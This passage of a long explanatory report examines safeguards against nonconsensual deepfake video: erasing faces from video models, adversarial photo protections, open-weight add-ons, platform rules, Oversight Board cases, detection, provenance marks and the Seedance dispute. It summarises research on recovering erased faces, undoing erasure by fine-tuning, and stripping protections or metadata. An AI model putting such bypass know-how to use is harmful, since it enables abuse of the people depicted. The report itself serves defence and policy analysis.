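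An average score of 90.7 per cent could mean that the model fails on a few pictures of every celebrity, or that it can no longer depict ten of them and depicts the other hundred almost as well as before. Developers who erase people from models should therefore publish the results for each person they meant to keep.

### Whether an erased face can come back

A model that has stopped showing someone may still be able to generate their face. *PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested whether video models could be steered into generating content that had supposedly been erased. The erasure methods were adding a negative prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and retraining its weights. Some of the erased content could be recovered after each method. For everyday objects such as parachutes, a classifier identified the requested object 56 per cent of the time before erasure. Negative prompts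 reduced this to 25 per cent, and the recovery test raised it to 35. Retraining reduced it to 7.4 per cent, and the test raised it to 10.3.

Some objects were missing from the early frames of a video and reappeared later, so a developer who checks only the opening would overestimate how much was erased. The faces of Obama and Trump did not show this pattern and were harder to recover. On a small version of CogVideoX, retraining reduced the similarity between generated faces and Trump's from 0.650 to 0.262, and the test raised it only to 0.297. On a larger version, the test recovered nothing of Trump's face and little of Obama's.

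That is encouraging, but the team tested only two faces and one kind of erasure. Failing to recover a face also doesn't prove that the model has lost it, because a different attempt might succeed. *TINA+* (2026) recovered recognisable features of three celebrities from image models that were supposed to have lost them.

### Why an uploaded face gets through

Erasure breaks a link that the model learned in training between a person's name and face. The model had probably never learned such a link for the dental hygienist whose photograph a man turned into a sexual video, so there was nothing to erase, and the man supplied her face himself with the photograph.

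*LETHE* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a face gets from a photograph into the later frames of a video. The model divides the photograph into patches and computes two lists of numbers for each: a key, which describes what the patch shows, and a value, which carries its appearance. Each patch of a later frame has a query, which the model compares with all the keys. The better a key matches, the more weight its value gets. The weights add up to 1, so the later frame's patch receives a weighted average of the values.

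Suppose, for simplicity, that each value is a single number: 10 for the hygienist's face, 6 for her jacket and 2 for the wall. In a later frame, a patch that is becoming her face might give these values weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and receive 9.4. A patch that is becoming the wall might use weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, and receive 2.6. The model can copy her face this way without having learned who she is.

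A developer can't remove this ability without ruining the product, because the same mechanism keeps a consenting user, a dog or a sofa looking the same from frame to frame. Erasing a general kind of content, such as nudity, is more realistic. Han and Li gave nude pictures to image models that had been altered to erase nudity. With five earlier erasure methods, 8 to 29 per cent of the results were free of nudity, but with ForceForget 96.4 per cent were. If a video model could be altered as successfully, the man could still animate the hygienist's face but would rarely get the video he wanted. Erasing nudity would not help the colleague in the sobbing video, which contained none.

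### Photographs that spoil the video

Another defence alters the photograph instead of the model. Before someone posts a picture, software changes its pixels slightly, so that it looks nearly the same to people but a model generates a bad video from it.

LETHE, published in October 2026, is designed to make the values of all the patches alike. If the three values in the example moved to 6.4, 6 and 5.6, the new face patch would receive 6.34 and the new wall patch 5.66, so the model could hardly distinguish them. Li and colleagues prove that the variance of what the later patches receive from the photograph can never exceed R², where R is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the values. In the example, R falls from 4 to 0.4, which lowers the limit from 16 to 0.16.

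Real models break down long before that. In a test, contracting the values directly inside a generator by 20 per cent damaged the face, and contracting them by 30 per cent left mostly blocks of colour. LETHE can alter only the photograph, so it searches for pixel changes that draw the values together and make later frames attend more to those values. It may change each colour value by at most 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

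Someone who has posted videos needs a different method. In *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that protecting each frame separately fails because the generator's compressor merges neighbouring frames and weakens the protective changes. Their July method, TC-UAP, learns a nine-frame pattern for each person and repeats it through all of that person's clips, including new ones. The pattern can protect against both animating a single frame and fine-tuning a generator on a set of clips, because it disrupts the compressor that both rely on.

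LETHE's tests used 350 close-up portraits and 350 pictures of people in action, each taken from a different video. The TC-UAP tests used three collections of face videos, with 20 people from each and 15 protected test clips per person. Both teams used the same recognition network to measure how closely the generated faces resembled the real person.

| Protection | Test | Similarity without protection | Similarity with protection |
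|---|---|---|---|
| LETHE | Portraits, Wan2.1 | 0.817 | 0.428 |
| LETHE | Portraits, CogVideoX | 0.661 | 0.297 |
| LETHE | Action pictures, Wan2.1 | 0.758 | 0.413 |
| LETHE | Action pictures, CogVideoX | 0.574 | 0.252 |
| TC-UAP | One frame animated by LTX-2.3 | 0.607 to 0.628 | 0.129 to 0.275 |
| TC-UAP | LTX-2.3 fine-tuned on the clips | 0.598 to 0.630 | 0.077 to 0.160 |

A person may still be recognisable at a score of 0.428. The commercial generator Kling averaged 0.416 with unprotected photographs in the FaithfulFaces test, though with different faces and harder prompts. But LETHE also visibly damages the video, which makes it less useful for deceiving or humiliating someone. On the Wan2.1 portraits, an automatic score for the quality of individual frames fell from 0.912 to 0.397.

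### What the protection survives

A posted photograph rarely reaches a generator unchanged, but LETHE stayed highly effective after JPEG compression, blurring, added noise and colour reduction. Tools designed to remove the protection restored only part of the likeness, raising the similarity on Wan2.1 from 0.43 to about 0.56.

LETHE also worked on generators it had not used to compute the changes, but less well. The similarity fell by about 40 per cent on two models built on the same design as Wan2.1, and by about 30 per cent on two with very different designs. The team did not test a commercial generator.

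TC-UAP still worked after three filters that blend neighbouring frames. With fine-tuning, the similarity stayed between about 0.10 and 0.14 in one collection, while it rose from almost 0 to about 0.5 for a comparison method without a steady pattern. But Huang and colleagues assumed that the protector has access to the generator's compressor, and they did not test compressed files. Neither team tested ordinary resizing on its own, which is a serious gap because websites routinely shrink pictures.

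Earlier protections did badly in an independent comparison, *IPV-Bench* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested five of them on four generators with 500 pictures, including 100 that showed faces. Only 4 of the 20 combinations of protection and generator changed the videos by more than measurement noise, and none did so on ByteDance's commercial Seedance. Random specks of the same maximum strength changed the videos by more than measurement noise on two generators, as many as the best protection did. In a further test on 150 pictures, three combinations worked at first, but compression or added noise weakened two of them.

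These results don't directly contradict LETHE's, because the comparison did not include LETHE and measured changes in the whole video rather than in the face. One of the five protections, I2VGuard, reduced face similarity from 0.817 to 0.582 in LETHE's test on Wan2.1. So a protection can weaken a likeness without disrupting the video much. But the failure on Seedance is a good reason to doubt any protection that nobody has tested on commercial generators.

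The changes are also sometimes visible, especially in smooth areas such as faces. On a scale that predicts how good a video looks to viewers, untouched clips scored about 100, clips protected by TC-UAP scored 83 to 85, and clips with random noise of the same maximum strength scored 93 to 94. That loss of quality might be acceptable in holiday clips but not in an actor's showreel.

The hygienist could not have used either method after the man copied her photograph. The clinic ran the website, so it would have had to protect the picture before posting it. Even then, the man could have photographed her himself. TC-UAP doesn't protect voices, so someone could still clone her voice from a protected clip.

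### When the user runs the model

Most of a hosted service's safeguards disappear when someone runs an open-weight model, such as CogVideoX or HunyuanVideo, on their own computer.

| Safeguard | What happens when a user runs the model |
|---|---|
| Name lists, upload checks and output classifiers | Disappear unless the user installs them |
| Consent checks and account suspensions | Disappear, because there is no account |
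| Erasure during generation, such as EraseSAE | Disappears if the user leaves it out |
| Erasure in the weights | Remains at first, but further training can undo it |
| Protective changes to a photograph | Remain, if they work on that model |
| Checks by a platform | Apply only if the user posts the video there |

EraseSAE leaves the model's original weights unchanged and acts only while the model generates a video. A company can apply it to every request on its own service, but someone who downloads the original model can still generate all five erased faces without having to bypass any protection.

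Erasing a person from a model's weights is harder to bypass, but a user can undo the erasure by fine-tuning the model on pictures of that person. The usual technique trains a small add-on file without changing the base model, and other people can download the file and use it with their own copy. An add-on can restore a face that the developer erased or add one that the model could never generate. Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found that a consumer-grade computer is enough to make an add-on.

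The team's 2025 count included almost 35,000 image-model variants, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 variants the team examined in detail, 96 per cent targeted women, and nothing suggested that the women had consented. Many variants had tags or descriptions that pointed to sexual use.

The team generated no images, for ethical reasons, so the count doesn't show how good the likenesses were. Downloads are also a poor measure of harm, since one person might never use a file and another might make thousands of pictures with it. The true number of variants is probably higher because the count left out privately shared files. The study covered still pictures, but an image-to-video generator can animate them.

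Most of the variants were on Civitai, a site for sharing models. When the team counted them, the site's terms already prohibited sexually explicit images of identifiable people, yet it hosted variants with sexual tags. Civitai has since banned models of real people altogether. The broader rule is easier to enforce because a moderator only has to establish that a model depicts a real person, often from its title, and doesn't have to guess what users will do with it. The ban also blocks models that people make of themselves.

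A ban on one site removes a searchable library where people could get a model of a particular woman without knowing how to make one. The 15 million downloads suggest that many relied on that convenience. The ban doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, or stop anyone from training new models and sharing them elsewhere. Laws against tools for intimate fakes may also apply to people who publish such models.

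## Platform rules and detection after publication

Someone who runs a video generator on their own computer faces no filter until they post the result. The platform then has the file, the caption and the account's history, but rarely the prompt or photograph used to make the video. It has to work out whether the video shows a real person and whether that person did what it shows, and then apply its rules, which permit many realistic fakes.

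### What platforms remove and what they label

YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI video that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. The examples in YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* include a generated match between two real tennis players and a public figure admitting to a theft that never happened. Creators don't have to disclose cartoons or a clone of their own voice used for dubbing. Since May 2026, the AI label has appeared directly below long videos and on top of short ones, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. A label alone doesn't reduce a video's recommendations or stop it from earning money.

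Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a stricter approach to unlabeled AI content on 2 December 2026. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Meta requires a label on realistic AI images, video and audio, and will limit the reach of anything it catches without one. Creators can restore the reach by adding the label or persuading Meta that it made a mistake. Meta will also stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule.

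TikTok requires labels on realistic AI-generated content, and its guidelines, as revised in September 2025, ban some depictions even when they are labeled. X's rules on manipulated media focus on deception and harm.

| Platform | Depictions it removes | Public figures and parody | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic fakes of an identifiable person, after weighing several factors | Weighs parody, satire and public interest | The person depicted or a legal representative, with a few exceptions |
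| Meta | Intimate fakes, and some manipulated images of private adults | Gives adult public figures less protection than private adults | Any user, but some rules need a report from the person depicted |
| TikTok | Fakes of minors, and of private adults without permission | Allows public figures, but not in false endorsements | Any user |
| X | Deceptive fakes likely to cause serious harm or confusion | Allows satire that doesn't confuse viewers about what is real | Any user, but some intimate images need a report from the person depicted |

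The colleague in the sobbing video has the simplest case on TikTok, because he is a private adult who didn't agree to it. On YouTube, he would have to file a privacy complaint. YouTube would then consider whether the video is realistic, whether it is labelled, whether others could recognise him and whether it is parody. It also considers whether a fake shows a public figure committing a crime, acting violently or endorsing a product or candidate, which presumably counts in favour of removal.

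YouTube doesn't accept complaints from spouses, siblings, coworkers or employers on behalf of the person depicted, although it makes exceptions for vulnerable people, children's parents and close relatives of the dead. The rule prevents strangers from removing videos that the people in them like, but the person depicted usually has to find the video before anyone can complain.

### Two rulings against Meta

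On Facebook, the colleague's obstacle would instead be Meta's narrow interpretation of the rule in its bullying policy that protects private adults from "unwanted manipulated imagery". Two cases before the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up in 2020 to make binding decisions about disputed posts, illustrate this interpretation.

In the first case, a Facebook user altered a news interview with a young volunteer who campaigns on women's health. The altered video showed her claiming an official health post and giving advice on eating while she ate junk food. Meta left it up because, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), its rule did not cover "fabrication or misrepresentation of a person's actions or conduct". By the same reasoning, the rule would not cover a video of a man begging for his job, although fake actions are the main thing a video generator adds to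 an ordinary photograph.

The second video made a Scottish Labour councillor appear to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women". She reported it herself, but Meta's systems didn't prioritize her report for human review, and the video and the album containing it drew more than 5,000 views, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026). According to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the company's protection against manipulated images did not cover adult public figures. Meta also decided that the video needed no AI label, partly because it seemed to be a joke.

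On 17 September 2026, the Board ordered Meta to remove both videos. It also made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). But it ordered the removal of the councillor's video because the video contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, 2026, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*). That reasoning wouldn't apply to a fake video of a councillor announcing the closure of a local school.

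### When a friend reports the video

In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged it the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread. Two users then reported it, and one of them appealed. According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, no human reviewed it until the Board took up the case.

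The user who appealed said the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account. Meta's specialists left the video up, visible only to adults. They said they had no indication that the woman was real, because she had not reported it. If she had, they would have removed it as nonconsensual intimate imagery.

Meta told the Board that it can't reliably verify whether someone is acting for the person depicted, and that false reports could lead it to remove images that adults had shared willingly. The Board overturned the decision in June 2026. It said Meta should treat AI-generated sexual impersonation as nonconsensual by default and let users name, in advance, friends or relatives who can report for them.

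Naming trusted people in advance answers much of Meta's objection, since the person depicted chooses who may speak for her. But she needs an account to name anyone, and the woman in this case had closed hers. The dental hygienist whose photograph a man turned into a sexual video might never have had one. The Board's first recommendation would help both of them more, although Meta would still have to establish that a video is generated and shows a real person.

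### How YouTube searches for a face

YouTube's likeness detection finds possible fakes before the person depicted knows about them. To enrol, adult creators agree to biometric processing, then submit a government identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube can take up to five days to check these. It computes a face template from the video and pictures of the creator in their own uploads.

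YouTube searches each new upload once for the faces of everyone enrolled. It has to scan the other faces in the video too, but says it discards those scans immediately and can't identify anyone who hasn't enrolled. Possible matches go into a list, which the creator can filter by views or by the size of the channel that posted them.

The creator watches each matched video and can then request removal for misuse of their likeness, make a copyright request if the video reuses their own footage, or archive the match and leave the video up. If they request removal, a YouTube employee may compare the video with a still from their enrolment video. YouTube then applies the same factors as for any other privacy complaint, so a correct match does not guarantee removal.

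YouTube doesn't search older uploads (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). Someone who enrols because a friend warned them about a fake therefore won't find it in the list, though they can still report it directly. The search is most useful to people who enrol before a fake is uploaded, but few private people have a reason to do that.

Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block a video completely. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists four grounds on which the uploader can dispute a claim: the person consented, the video is parody or in the public interest, nobody altered it with AI, or the person isn't in it. The last ground covers errors in face matching, which become more likely as more people enrol. A claim doesn't put a strike on the uploader's channel, and labelling the video as AI-generated is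 not a defence.

### Expansion and results

YouTube developed the tool with Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, and began testing it with a few well-known creators in 2025.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opens to creators in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme |
| March 2026 | Adds a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists |
| April 2026 | Adds entertainers and their agents, even without a YouTube channel |
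| May 2026 | Opens to all adult creators, though not in every country |
| August 2026 | Likeness claims can block videos |
| December 2026 | Begins to detect imitations of participating artists' singing voices |

The most recent change came on 4 December, when *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) announced the search for singing voices. YouTube also planned to add speaking voices during 2026 to make matches more accurate (Stout, *Made on YouTube 2026*). Other platforms are following. *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported TikTok's test in July.

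In March 2026, YouTube said creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal over the past year. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, said most matches were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business", according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* reports that YouTube called the number of removals "very small".

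Hanif may be right that creators don't mind most of what they find. A low number of removals could also mean that the search misses many fakes, that creators don't have time to review the list, or that YouTube rejects their requests. To distinguish between these explanations, YouTube would have to publish the number of matches, the share of matches that were generated, the number of removal requests, and the share of requests it granted. An independent tester could measure how many fakes the search misses by uploading harmless fakes of enrolled volunteers.

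### Why a matching face doesn't prove a forgery

YouTube warns enrolled creators that the list may include real footage of them, such as clips of their own videos on other channels. Face matching can't prevent this, because it is meant to give similar embeddings to all pictures of the same person. A perfect fake of an actor has almost the same embedding as a real photograph of him, while a poor fake may match less well. Raising the match threshold would therefore remove the poor fakes first and keep the real footage.

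A platform therefore needs separate evidence that somebody generated or altered the video. As with refusals, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when fakes are rare. If 100 of 10,000 uploads showing the actor are fakes, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real videos will flag 90 fakes and 495 real videos. The actor could check all 585 by hand, but blocking them automatically would be reckless because most of them are real.

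### Traces left by the generator

One kind of detector looks for artefacts, the traces that generation leaves in a video. Developers train a classifier on many real and generated clips, and it learns whatever differences separate them. In a face swap, the artefact may be a faint boundary where the new face meets the old head. In a wholly generated clip, it may be regular patterns left by the network that expands the latent into frames, noise unlike a camera's, or small features that change shape from frame to frame.

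A new generator may leave different traces, so a classifier trained on videos from older generators can miss the new ones. When platforms compress videos to save space, they discard fine detail that viewers hardly notice but that contains many of the traces. Compression also adds patterns that a detector can mistake for signs of generation in a real video.

Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) measured the combined effect in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They then ran open-source detectors that had done well on older academic tests. They evaluated the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

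The detectors' AUC fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. A fall of 50 per cent would take a detector from 0.98 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on the new material did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. The files had been through real platforms, which makes the test more realistic than one made in a laboratory but also means it can't separate the effect of new generators from the effect of compression.

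General AI models had trouble with newer generators too. *Video Reality Test* (2025) tested whether they could tell real ASMR clips (soft sounds such as tapping and whispering) from generated ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, was right 56 per cent of the time on clips from Google's Veo 3.1 Fast, when guessing would give 50. Human experts reached about 81 per cent. None of these models was a specialised detector, and both Veo and Gemini have since improved, so the result is weak evidence of whether generators or detectors are ahead now.

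YouTube uses automatic detection to label videos, where mistakes do less harm than in removals. If its systems wrongly label a video as AI-generated, the creator can usually change the setting. This sensibly protects against false alarms, but dishonest creators can also change a correct label, at the risk of penalties if YouTube finds out.

### One person's habitual movements

Another kind of detector checks whether the person in the video moves as they usually do. Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019) developed this approach in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*. Their software tracks 20 measurements of the face and head, such as how far the eyebrows rise, how the head turns and how wide the mouth opens. For each ten-second clip, it calculates how strongly every pair of measurements moves together, which gives 190 correlations.

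A politician might, for instance, tend to lift her head when she raises her eyebrows, which would give that pair of movements a strongly positive correlation. The team trained a separate model on real footage of each politician to learn which combinations are normal for that person. A new clip that falls far outside the normal range is suspicious. If a forger puts her face on footage of an impersonator, the head and eyebrows would still move the way the impersonator moves them.

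This method needs no examples from the generator that made the fake, and compression affects large head movements much less than it affects fine detail. But it needs hours of footage of the person, which usually exist only for public figures. People also move differently when they read a speech, chat with a friend or have a cold, so a real clip from an unfamiliar setting may look abnormal. Generators that accept video references, such as Seedance 2.5, may also copy a person's habits of movement along with their face.

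### Marks that travel with the file

Provenance marks record how a file was made, so a platform doesn't have to infer it from the video itself. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers and technology companies. A generator that follows the standard attaches a record containing the tool's name and a cryptographic hash of the content, and signs the record with a secret key. A platform recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed the video without signing it again, the hashes differ.

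The signature makes it hard to forge a record in another company's name. But the record is easy to remove and is often lost by accident, because it is stored alongside the picture rather than in it. Many programs drop it when they save a new copy, and screen recordings don't capture it, so a missing record is not evidence that a video is real.

Google's SynthID puts a watermark into the picture itself, so the mark can survive compression and cropping that would destroy attached metadata. The generator makes tiny changes across the frames, and a trained detector looks for that pattern. But SynthID identifies only the output of generators that use it, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave out any step that adds a watermark.

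YouTube treats these marks as stronger evidence than its own detector's results. Creators can't remove YouTube's label if it was applied because C2PA metadata showed the video was fully generated or because they used YouTube's own AI tools. Meta told the Oversight Board that in September 2025, when the Instagram video appeared, it was not detecting C2PA metadata in videos at scale. The Board has repeatedly pressed Meta on this. In a case about a video from the Israel-Iran conflict, it recommended separate rules for AI-generated content, covering provenance, labels and disclosure.

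### The European labelling duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and can be detected as artificial. Anyone who uses a generator professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

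The article has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in AIR Media-Tech's guide for creators, *YouTube AI Policy 2026*. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act's duty to disclose would apply to a mattress shop that generates an advertisement with an actor's face, but not to a man who posts a generated video of a sobbing colleague as a joke, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The provider of the generator he used would still have to mark the file, so a platform that detects the mark could label the video without his help. Article 50 doesn't require platforms to do this, but the Digital Services Act lists marking deepfakes among the steps that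 very large platforms may take to reduce risks.

### Tests of labelling and removal

In 2025 the publication Indicator tested several large platforms with 516 posts of AI-generated pictures and videos, and the platforms labelled only about 30 per cent of them. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video, with its C2PA metadata intact, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and they had to open the description to see this. Both tests came before YouTube moved its labels and before Meta's new rule, so they are a baseline for judging those changes.

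Whether a platform removes an image can depend heavily on which reporting form a person uses. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude pictures on X. They reported 25 as copyright infringement, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. They reported the other 25 as nonconsensual nudity, and X had removed none after three weeks. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference, even with only 50 pictures.

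The most likely explanation is that American copyright law exposed X to damages if it ignored a valid notice, while no federal law then required it to act on the other reports. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has since created a 48-hour removal duty for intimate images, but that duty doesn't cover the sobbing video. A creator who finds a fake built from their own footage may still do better with YouTube's copyright form than with its likeness form, although copyright has exceptions too.

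### Faces in scam advertisements

Scammers often use the faces of creators whom audiences trust. Mikhail Varshavski, a physician known on YouTube as Doctor Mike, was one of the first testers of the platform's likeness detection tool. In 2025 he told CNBC about a fake of himself on TikTok promoting a supplement he had never heard of. YouTube's tool could not have found it on TikTok. To find fakes across platforms, he would need to enrol with each one that offers such a tool and search the others himself.

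YouTube's *Impersonation policy* forbids using an AI-generated likeness or voice to falsely suggest that someone owns or authorises a channel. It adds that disclosing the use of AI is "not a free pass" to impersonate someone.

Enforcement has been weaker. In June 2025, the Oversight Board ruled on a Facebook post with a manipulated video of the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoting an online game. One user had reported it more than 50 times, and it had more than 600,000 views. The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave it up and criticised Meta for not letting its ordinary reviewers enforce the rule against fake endorsements by famous people. A reviewer can reject an advertisement that promises easy money from a game without using an artefact detector.

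Meta began testing face matching against such advertisements in 2024. When its systems flag a suspected scam advertisement that shows a public figure, they compare the face with pictures from that person's Facebook and Instagram profiles. If the faces match and Meta confirms the scam, it blocks the advertisement. Meta does not have to decide whether the clip is real or generated, as creators using YouTube's tool must, because fraudulent advertisements are forbidden either way.

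## Public figures, living and dead

Meta's face matching for scam advertisements protects public figures, and Google's celebrity filter rejects realistic pictures of prominent people. A company would get poor results if it used the detailed definition of a public figure in American defamation law to decide whom to block.

### The legal definition and the blocklist

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that public officials suing for defamation over their official conduct must prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended this rule to public figures, whom it defined in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974). A few people are so famous or influential that they are public figures for all purposes. Others are public figures only for a particular controversy, usually one they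 chose to join. Everyone else is a private figure, and states can let them win by proving negligence.

The Court gave two reasons for protecting public figures less. They can usually reach an audience to answer a false claim, and most of them have accepted the risk of scrutiny. A blocklist instead protects famous people more than anyone else. It also can't represent someone who is public for only one purpose. A scientist who campaigns against a dam may be a public figure in a dispute about the dam and a private one in a dispute about her marriage, but a blocklist would block her face in both cases or in neither.

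A blocklist based on fame would probably treat these five people as follows.

| Person | American defamation law | On the blocklist? | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Public official | Yes | Refuses news and commentary |
| Town councillor | Public official | No | Misses a fake resignation speech |
| Film star | Public figure for all purposes | Yes | Refuses a film the star agreed to |
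| Person briefly in the news | Usually private | No, or added late | Misses the first wave of fakes |
| Crime victim | Usually private | No | Misses fakes of the crime |

The United States has roughly half a million elected officials, most of them local. If a generator added them all to its gallery, and its software matched two different people once in a million comparisons, an unlisted person would have about a 39 per cent chance of matching at least one official. A generator therefore can't protect every councillor this way without also refusing to depict many unlisted people.

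News coverage doesn't by itself make someone a public figure. Ilya Wolston was in the newspapers in 1958 after he failed to appear before a grand jury investigating Soviet spying. A book published in 1974 called him a Soviet agent, and he sued. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that he was a private figure because he had not tried to influence any public debate. Most crime victims have an even stronger claim to be private, but their photographs may be widely published for a week, long enough for strangers to animate them. At the request of a victim or her family, a service could add her face to the list it blocks for a few months with little increase in false matches.

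### Why fame makes blocking both easier and costlier

The people a generator depicts best are also the easiest for it to block. The model learns a film star's face from thousands of captioned photographs, and a few of them are enough to add her to a gallery of faces to block. A private person is usually missing from both the training data and the gallery, but a user can still upload his photograph to have the generator depict him.

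Journalists, historians and voters all have good reasons to show a president, while few strangers have a good reason to show a dental hygienist. Refusing every unverified request is therefore harder to justify for famous people. When a wrongful video did 50 times as much harm as a harmless one did good, refusal was justified if more than about 2 per cent of requests were wrongful. For a president, the benefit is probably higher because public debate is valuable, and the harm may be lower because he can answer a fake on national television the same day. If the harm were only five times the benefit, the threshold would be about 17 per cent.

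A service could therefore reasonably be stricter about depictions of the hygienist than of the president, although depictions of the president are far easier to block. In practice, companies are under more pressure to protect famous people, who have agents, unions and lawyers.

### Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt and Seedance

On 11 February 2026, the filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted about a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a ruined rooftop, made with ByteDance's generator Seedance 2.0. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) includes his post. The clip had 1.7 million views on X within about a week, according to TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman*.

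The next day, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, told ByteDance to stop infringing its members' copyright. On 13 February the actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*.

Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, and Paramount sent one a day later, TechSpot reported. Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony did the same. On 20 February the MPA sent its own letter, its first to a major AI company, and gave ByteDance a week to explain in writing what it had done, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

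ByteDance had already promised stronger safeguards for intellectual property and likeness, according to PetaPixel's *Hollywood is Freaking Out*. The studios could not easily have forced it to act. PetaPixel cites Aaron Moss of the blog Copyright Lately, who says that serving a complaint in China can take up to two years, and that three studios suing another Chinese AI company, MiniMax, were still trying to serve theirs after five months. In March, Senators Peter Welch and Marsha Blackburn urged ByteDance to shut down Seedance 2.0 (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, 2026).

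ByteDance relaunched Seedance 2.0 in late March through its video editor CapCut. The first users were paying customers in seven countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico, and American customers got access on 7 April. According to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026), users could not make videos from images or videos that contained real faces. A separate system blocked unauthorised use of intellectual property, and an invisible watermark helped the company identify clips shared elsewhere.

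The restriction on faces protects private people as well as film stars, because CapCut doesn't have to identify them. But it also stops people from animating their own photographs. The restriction alone doesn't stop a prompt that names Tom Cruise, whose face the model has probably learned. CapCut says it also blocks prompts that break its rules, but its announcement gives no figure for how many it misses. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) mentions tests in which users could still get videos that evoked a real person without reproducing them exactly.

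The restriction was also CapCut's own and was not built into the model, Seedance 2.0. ComfyUI customers could use real faces after passing a liveness check, and Venice customers could use them after stating that they had permission.

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. According to WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, Deadline reported in August on research that found the new version was blocking attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. WorldPing's summary omits who the researchers were, how many requests they made and what counted as a block. The finding suggests improvement but doesn't provide a failure rate. "Intellectual property" would also cover a character like Spider-Man more clearly than a real person like Tom Cruise.

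### Characters and faces

On 17 August 2026, ByteDance and the MPA announced an agreement on safeguards for Seedance and the image model Seedream. It covers both models on services including TikTok, CapCut and the AI platform Dreamina. Knapp (2026), in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, notes that the two sides gave no specifics. Outsiders therefore can't check whether ByteDance keeps to the agreement, and ByteDance could loosen the safeguards without anyone noticing, as The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* points out. The Next Web adds that the agreement is not a licence and does little about the studios' complaint that ByteDance trained its models on their films.

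The public descriptions of the agreement are about copyright. MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026) describes a framework for intellectual property. The statements by the MPA's chairman and ByteDance's general counsel, reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), don't mention faces, voices or actors.

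A studio can own a character but not an actor's face. A generated clip of Darth Vader in his helmet copies a Disney character and shows nobody's face, though it may imitate an actor's voice. One of the early Seedance videos showed Elijah Wood as Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, so both a studio and Wood could object. A filter that detects Frodo's costume and setting might catch that clip, but it would miss a clip of Wood in an ordinary suit.

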